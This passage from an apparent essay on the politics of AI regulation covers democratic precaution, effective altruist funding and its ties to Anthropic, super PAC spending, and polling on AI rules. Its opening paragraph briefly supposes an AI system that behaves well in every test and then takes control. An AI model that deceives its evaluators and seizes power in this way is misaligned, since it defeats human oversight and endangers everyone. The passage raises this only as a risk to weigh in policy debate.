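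Democracies can act before a catastrophe happens. They license medicines and nuclear reactors in advance, and open debate lets critics point out dangers that officials have missed. Smaller accidents can also serve as warnings, as the Hugging Face breach did for the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. These methods work best when a catastrophe resembles the accidents before it. They would fail if a system behaved well in every test and then took control. A dictator would have no better way to detect such a system, and fewer people would be free to warn about it.

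If we value being able to correct errors, we have reason to treat reversible and irreversible choices differently. A legislature can repeal a two-year pause if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but it cannot undo extinction. This favours caution when there is serious evidence of danger. It also counts against a permanent ban or a powerful global regulator, which later voters might be unable to remove.

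### Effective altruists and AI companies

Future people cannot choose their representatives, so those who speak for them are often researchers and campaigners supported by wealthy donors. Some critics think this gives a small movement too much power to restrict AI. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the president's allies were trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Crozier (2026) objected in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies backed groups warning about AI.

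The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accuses effective altruists of a premeditated campaign that used the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Much of its evidence is past jobs, donations, conference talks and accounts on the movement's forum. These links show that many campaigners know one another and share funders, but not that their fears are false or that they planned events in secret. About 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter calling for a slowdown.

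The movement does have a lot of money. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave a total of $1.25 billion in 2025, according to Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*. Probably only part of that went to AI, since effective altruists also fund work on global poverty and farm animals.

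Other critics think the movement is too close to the companies it ought to challenge. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Amodei denies being part of it. It adds that his former roommate Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, is married to his sister Daniela, another founder of Anthropic. In 2025, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic, according to the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. Greenwood complains that safety researchers and company employees go to the same parties and share houses. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

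*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, makes the most careful version of this criticism. A safety group that depends on wealth from Anthropic will find it harder to say that the state should constrain Anthropic, even if everyone involved is honest. Such money is likely to go to groups that evaluate models rather than to groups that want the company to stop. This would help explain why some critics find the movement too restrictive and others find it too friendly to industry, since it may favour regulation, but mainly the kind that leaves its donors in business.

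### Money for and against regulation

Companies that oppose strict rules also spend heavily. Much of the money on both sides goes through super PACs, American groups that may spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but may not coordinate with candidates. The figures below date from before the November 2026 elections and come from Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* and, for employees, its *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

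| Source of money | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, which has ties to OpenAI | Elect candidates who favour weaker regulation | More than $50 million raised |
| Public First Action | Promote stronger safeguards | Nearly $50 million raised, according to its leader |
| Three super PACs allied with Public First Action | Elect candidates who favour stronger safeguards | $3.48 million spent |
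| Anthropic employees | Direct gifts to campaigns, apparently including candidates who want stricter rules | More than $880,000 |
| OpenAI employees | Direct gifts to campaigns | More than $300,000 |

Public First Action could use much less of its money in elections, although the two largest sums look equal. Its total appears to include $20 million from Anthropic, which the company barred it from using to influence federal races. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

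Voters often cannot find out who funds political groups that campaign on AI. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, although it campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Build American AI, which promotes rules that OpenAI and Andreessen's firm prefer, also hides its donors. If disclosure laws covered both groups, voters could judge whether those who claim to speak for future generations, or for innovation, have a financial interest in the outcome.

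Leaving the decisions to the state would not solve the problem. In an interview for Persuasion, the political scientist Yascha Mounk worried that neither governments nor private companies can safely control a technology as powerful as AI. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, explained that officials can legally buy and analyse much of Americans' personal data, and that AI makes it cheap to do this to everyone.

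### What the public wants

Most Americans appear to want AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The *Politico* poll that Forlini cites suggests that people also worry about extinction. Greenwood points to more immediate concerns, citing, for example, a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work.

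Barrett and Schmidt cite a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter in which most legal professionals and ordinary people thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. This weakens the claim that only a small movement cares about future people.

These results give legislators good reason to think that safety rules would be popular. They are much weaker evidence of support for a long moratorium, because people who accept slower development in general may change their minds when a ban delays a treatment they need or eliminates their job. To measure support for a particular ban, researchers would have to tell people its length and likely drawbacks, and ask whether they would still support it after ten years without a catastrophe.
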